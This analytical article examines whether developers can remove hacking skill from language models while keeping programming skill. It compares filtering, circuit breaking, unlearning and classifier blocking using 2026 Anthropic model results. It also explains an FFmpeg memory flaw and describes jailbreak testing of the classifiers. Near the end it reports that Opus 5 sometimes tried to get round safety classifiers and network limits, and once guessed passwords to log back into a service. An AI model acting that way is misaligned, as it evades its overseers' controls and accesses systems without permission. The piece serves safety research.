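EleutherAI's filtered models could still use facts given to them in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary but easy with it. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well, as did their unfiltered counterpart.

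Circuit breaking did prevent this. Models with this safeguard performed poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But after further training on the subject, every model, including those with both safeguards, could use the facts in its prompt.

EleutherAI points out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private could make use of this weakness by giving a database of the missing knowledge only to trusted users. This would be a cheap way to offer two versions of one model, as Shah and colleagues propose. It would work less well for programming, because the developer would also have to detect and block any manuals and example programs that other users pasted in, including reworded ones.

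Using circuit breaking against programming would also risk damaging skills a developer wants to keep. A model that can't use a manual it is given might have trouble with a new mathematical notation or the rules of an unfamiliar board game.

Writing a program from a manual is much harder than answering a question from a summary, because the model has to choose among the manual's rules and combine them in the right order, rather than just find an answer in the text. Talkie mostly failed at this even with finished programs to imitate, but a model that can already work through a ten-step proof may be able to write a ten-line program fairly easily.

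## Removing hacking skill while keeping programming skill

Coding is a large part of what customers pay for, so developers who worry about hacking want to remove only the hacking skill. Hacking is a narrower skill than programming but probably harder to remove, because attackers and the people who repair software look for the same mistakes in the same code. The nearest thing to a practical test is Anthropic's attempt to hold back hacking ability in some of its 2026 models while continuing to improve their coding.

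### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do what the attacker wants. Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate capabilities.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which decodes video for nearly every major service. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices, numbered from 0, and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Every entry starts at 65,535, which means the block has not yet been assigned to a slice. An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so none of them has that number. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number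 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, writes data outside the memory it is allowed to use, and crashes.

Finding this flaw takes careful reading and a little arithmetic, and a programmer needs the same skills to fix it. But Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit the flaw to do more than crash the program, because the attacker controls only a few bytes.

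Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw without human help. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at hacking. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can't prevent a model from gaining hacking skill just by not training for it. But Anthropic has not published the training data. The pretraining data may have included a lot of material about security, and the model's coding practice may have included fixing security flaws.

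### Claude Opus 4.7

About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" these abilities, meaning to lower them without lowering the model's other abilities. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what the efforts were, whether they worked, or whether the released model includes their results.

The scores are consistent with a small effect. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. But the two were about level in hacking, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 74. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote full exploits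 in three trials (1.2 per cent) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8 per cent).

Coding improved while hacking stayed about the same, as would happen after a successful reduction. But partial successes in the Firefox test rose from about 23 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 35 per cent for Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's later figures for the newer model. The near-tie on CyberGym could also mean that the upgrade happened not to help with reproducing flaws. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the efforts to reduce hacking skill, and it has not published such a comparison.

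### Claude Opus 5

For the next two Opus models, Anthropic describes a simpler approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares them with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
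|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80 |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| FrontierCode | Repairs good enough to accept | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding a flaw, with no hints | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| Firefox | Writing a full exploit | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| ExploitBench | Taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0.5 | 24 | 32 |
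| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out attacks with several stages | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

All figures are percentages. The ExploitBench row comes from the number of complete exploits in 410 runs per model. Anthropic turned off its blocking safeguards for the hacking tests. The coding scores in the last column are for Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added safeguards.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the most informative, because Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of the training of both. Coding scores rose by 7 to 10 points from the first to the second. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets (entry points into open-source programs) in which the model found a flaw doubled, and the share of Firefox trials with a full exploit rose sixfold. Leaving out hacking practice did not stop hacking skill from improving, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model becoming more capable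 in general.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equal at coding and at finding flaws, but Opus 5 is much worse at exploiting them. We would expect this if finding flaws is mostly ordinary programming skill and writing exploits takes special practice. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz partly attributes the weakness to the missing cyber training.

Mythos Preview makes that explanation less convincing. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train that model to hack either, yet Mythos Preview wrote full exploits in 70.8 per cent of Firefox trials, compared with 52.4 per cent for Opus 5, and took full control of 12 targets in OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4. Perhaps "did not explicitly train" and "intentionally avoided training" describe quite different training methods. Or perhaps the Mythos models are larger, and size matters more for exploits than for repairs. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5,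 so it may be smaller, but Anthropic doesn't publish sizes.

Opus 5 is not behind on every test of exploitation, either. ExploitBench also counts how many of 16 steps towards an exploit a model completes, and Opus 5 averaged 10.14 while Mythos Preview averaged 9.90. Anthropic tested the two models months apart, but Opus 4.8 scored almost the same both times (5.45 and 5.56), so the comparison is reasonable.

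The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings the system card reproduces, found an even smaller gap. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed an attack on one company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a better-defended network that no model has fully broken into, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. Even so, whatever Anthropic left out of training did not prevent Opus 5 from attacking a small, weakly defended company.

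### What the scores cannot show

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the release, lists Opus 5's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The system card mentions filtering but doesn't indicate whether Anthropic filtered out text about hacking. "Cyber tasks" may therefore mean only exercises in the later stages of training. If so, Opus 5's pretraining data could still have included thousands of published accounts of real attacks.

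The near-equal coding scores are also less exact than they look. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which can lower Fable 5's score. This happened in 26 per cent of its trials on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks. If it also happened on the coding tests in the table, Mythos 5 is a better programmer than its column suggests, and that may explain part of its lead in hacking.

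A proper test would compare two models trained alike except that one saw no hacking material. Anthropic's researchers have run this comparison on small models for text about weapons. For hacking, small models might not help, since the skill becomes substantial only in very capable ones. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), every model could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but among Anthropic's models, only Opus 4.6 and later ones made any progress towards exploiting them.

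### Other developers

Few if any other large developers seem to have announced an attempt to train hacking skill out of a model while keeping its coding skill. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, but announced no similar filter for hacking.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become by training it to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking contests. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This was a reason to release gpt-oss with its hacking ability intact, but the argument depends on that ability being modest, so it would not work for a model like Mythos 5.

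### Unlearning hacking knowledge

Most research on removing hacking skill uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Of these, 1,987 are about cyber security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both WMDP and the unlearning method RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

These are the scores of Zephyr 7B, a small open model, where guessing would give 25 per cent:

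| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cyber security | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.1 | 57.1 |

RMU removed most of the measured knowledge and lowered the average general knowledge score by one point, but some subjects close to the target lost much more. The model kept its score on college computer science questions but lost its knowledge of introductory computer security, much of which is about defence. RMU therefore separated computer security from computer science, but did not separate attack from defence. Similarly, the model kept its knowledge of general biology but lost introductory virology.

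It is also doubtful how much hacking ability RMU removed. A model can fail a question about the name of an attack tool and still notice that a counter exceeds the range of the table it is compared with. The researchers tested general ability with MMLU and a set of 80 conversation tasks, only ten of which involve coding, so the results are weak evidence of whether programming ability survived.

More recent methods are more precise, but researchers still test them mostly on facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, Sondej and Yang (2025) note that unlearning tends to disrupt internal patterns that a model uses for many kinds of text. Their method identifies these patterns and leaves them alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, it made hazardous facts about biology and hacking much harder to restore than circuit breaking did, while damaging general performance less. Roland and colleagues (2026) included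 cyber security among the four unwanted subjects in their experiments with removable modules, but they measured how well the model predicted text on it.

None of this work shows that a developer can remove the ability to find new flaws from a model that programs well. Researchers could test this by running a model on both SWE-bench and a test like OSS-Fuzz after unlearning. If the model could still repair software but no longer find flaws, the two skills would be separable in practice.

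### What makes a capability removable

Four properties of a capability seem to predict how well a developer can remove it:

| | Weapons biology | Programming | Hacking, with programming kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or skill | Mostly knowledge | Mostly skill, plus facts about languages and libraries | Known flaws and tools are knowledge; finding and exploiting new flaws is skill |
| Overlap with wanted abilities | Moderate, with biology and medicine | Moderate, with mathematics and structured reasoning | Very large, with repairing software |
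| How much a model can infer | Little | A lot, given the rules of a language | A lot, from programming alone |
| How well a developer can label the data | Fairly well | Very well for programs, less well for explanations and pseudocode | Poorly |

How much a model loses when one skill is removed depends mainly on how much that skill overlaps with the ones being kept. Filtering medical text out of the training data did little harm to performance in biology, and the evidence on code suggests that leaving code out would weaken general reasoning only a little, at least in small models. Repairing software safely, however, requires noticing the flaws an attacker would use. A model that could not notice them would write insecure code and approve insecure code written by others.

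How long removal lasts depends on how much of the removed knowledge a model can infer. A model can't work out the details of a pathogen from general biology, which is one reason EleutherAI's filtered models resisted retraining. But a model that understands programming can find that a program fails to check the length of a message by reading its code. The rise in hacking skill from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence that a good programmer needs little special instruction to find flaws.

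Labelling is a problem because the same text can teach both attack and defence. Suppose a program accepts messages of any length but has room for only 64 characters. A maintainer repairs it by adding a line that rejects anything longer. A model should learn to write ordinary repairs like this one, but an attacker can also learn from it that a message of 65 characters will do something unintended in every copy that still lacks the repair. ExploitBench uses repairs this way, giving the model a vulnerable program along with the change that fixes it. A filter that removed all such repairs would remove these lessons in attack, but also some of the best material on writing secure software.

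On these measures, weapons biology is the easiest of the three to remove, programming is harder, and hacking is the hardest. That would fit the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better against broad domains than against narrow behaviours. It also means the surest way to remove hacking skill may be to remove programming skill too, which few developers would accept. The ranking is a judgement from incomplete evidence, since nobody has tested all three in the same model.

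Hacking may itself be separable into parts. Writing an exploit for a modern browser takes specialised knowledge that ordinary programmers rarely need, such as how the browser arranges its memory and how to escape the sandbox around a web page. Published exploits are also easier to recognise than repairs. If a developer can remove any part of hacking easily and with little loss of programming skill, it is probably exploit writing. The pattern of Opus 5's scores weakly supports this idea.

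### Blocking requests instead

A developer can also leave the skill in the model and stop people from using it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) check each request to Fable 5. If a request appears to be about hacking, biology or chemistry, or copying the model, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told. Approved security organisations can use Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5. This arrangement is close to the one Shah and colleagues proposed, except that the public version still contains the skill.

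Opus 5 has a two-stage version of these checks. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to judge it. Running the language model on all traffic would presumably take much more compute.

Blocking works far better than anything developers have achieved through training. Safeguards cut the share of known flaws that Opus 4.8 reproduced in CyberGym from 78.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and its share of full or partial successes in the Firefox test from 68.8 per cent to zero. Anthropic's efforts to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill through training were followed by a fall of about one point on CyberGym.

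Blocking can also make distinctions that training cannot easily make. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because the program's owners usually have it. The classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Both searches use much the same skill, so training could not easily prevent one and allow the other. The developer can also adjust the classifiers if they block the wrong things. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to be triggered about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's.

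But blocking also interferes with harmless work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but admitted that they were stricter than it would like. They affect some users more than that average suggests, as the diverted trials on FrontierBench show. On the same tasks, Opus 5's narrower classifiers intervened in only 4 per cent of trials.

Determined users can also try to get round the checks. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. For Opus 5, one testing company completed a single hacking task in about 100 hours, using a method tailored to that task. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and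 aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

The more basic objection is that blocking works only on a service the developer controls. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 could run the model without its classifiers, and a developer who releases weights openly can't rely on classifiers either. In both cases, people can't use the model for hacking only if it lacks the skill, and only until someone trains the skill back in.

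Blocking is also less reassuring when the danger is the model's own behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, apparently to finish the user's task. More rarely, it tried to get into services without permission. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A model without hacking skill would be less able to defeat such controls, although guessing passwords takes no programming and very little knowledge of security.

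For a hosted model that people use to write software, blocking is currently the better option. It stops most misuse, leaves coding ability intact, and lets the developer give defenders access. Leaving exploit practice out of training is still worthwhile, because it may limit what an attacker gains when a classifier fails, and Opus 5's coding scores show no sign that it does much harm to programming skill. The developer of an openly released model has to choose between accepting the hacking ability that comes with good programming and giving up some of the programming ability.
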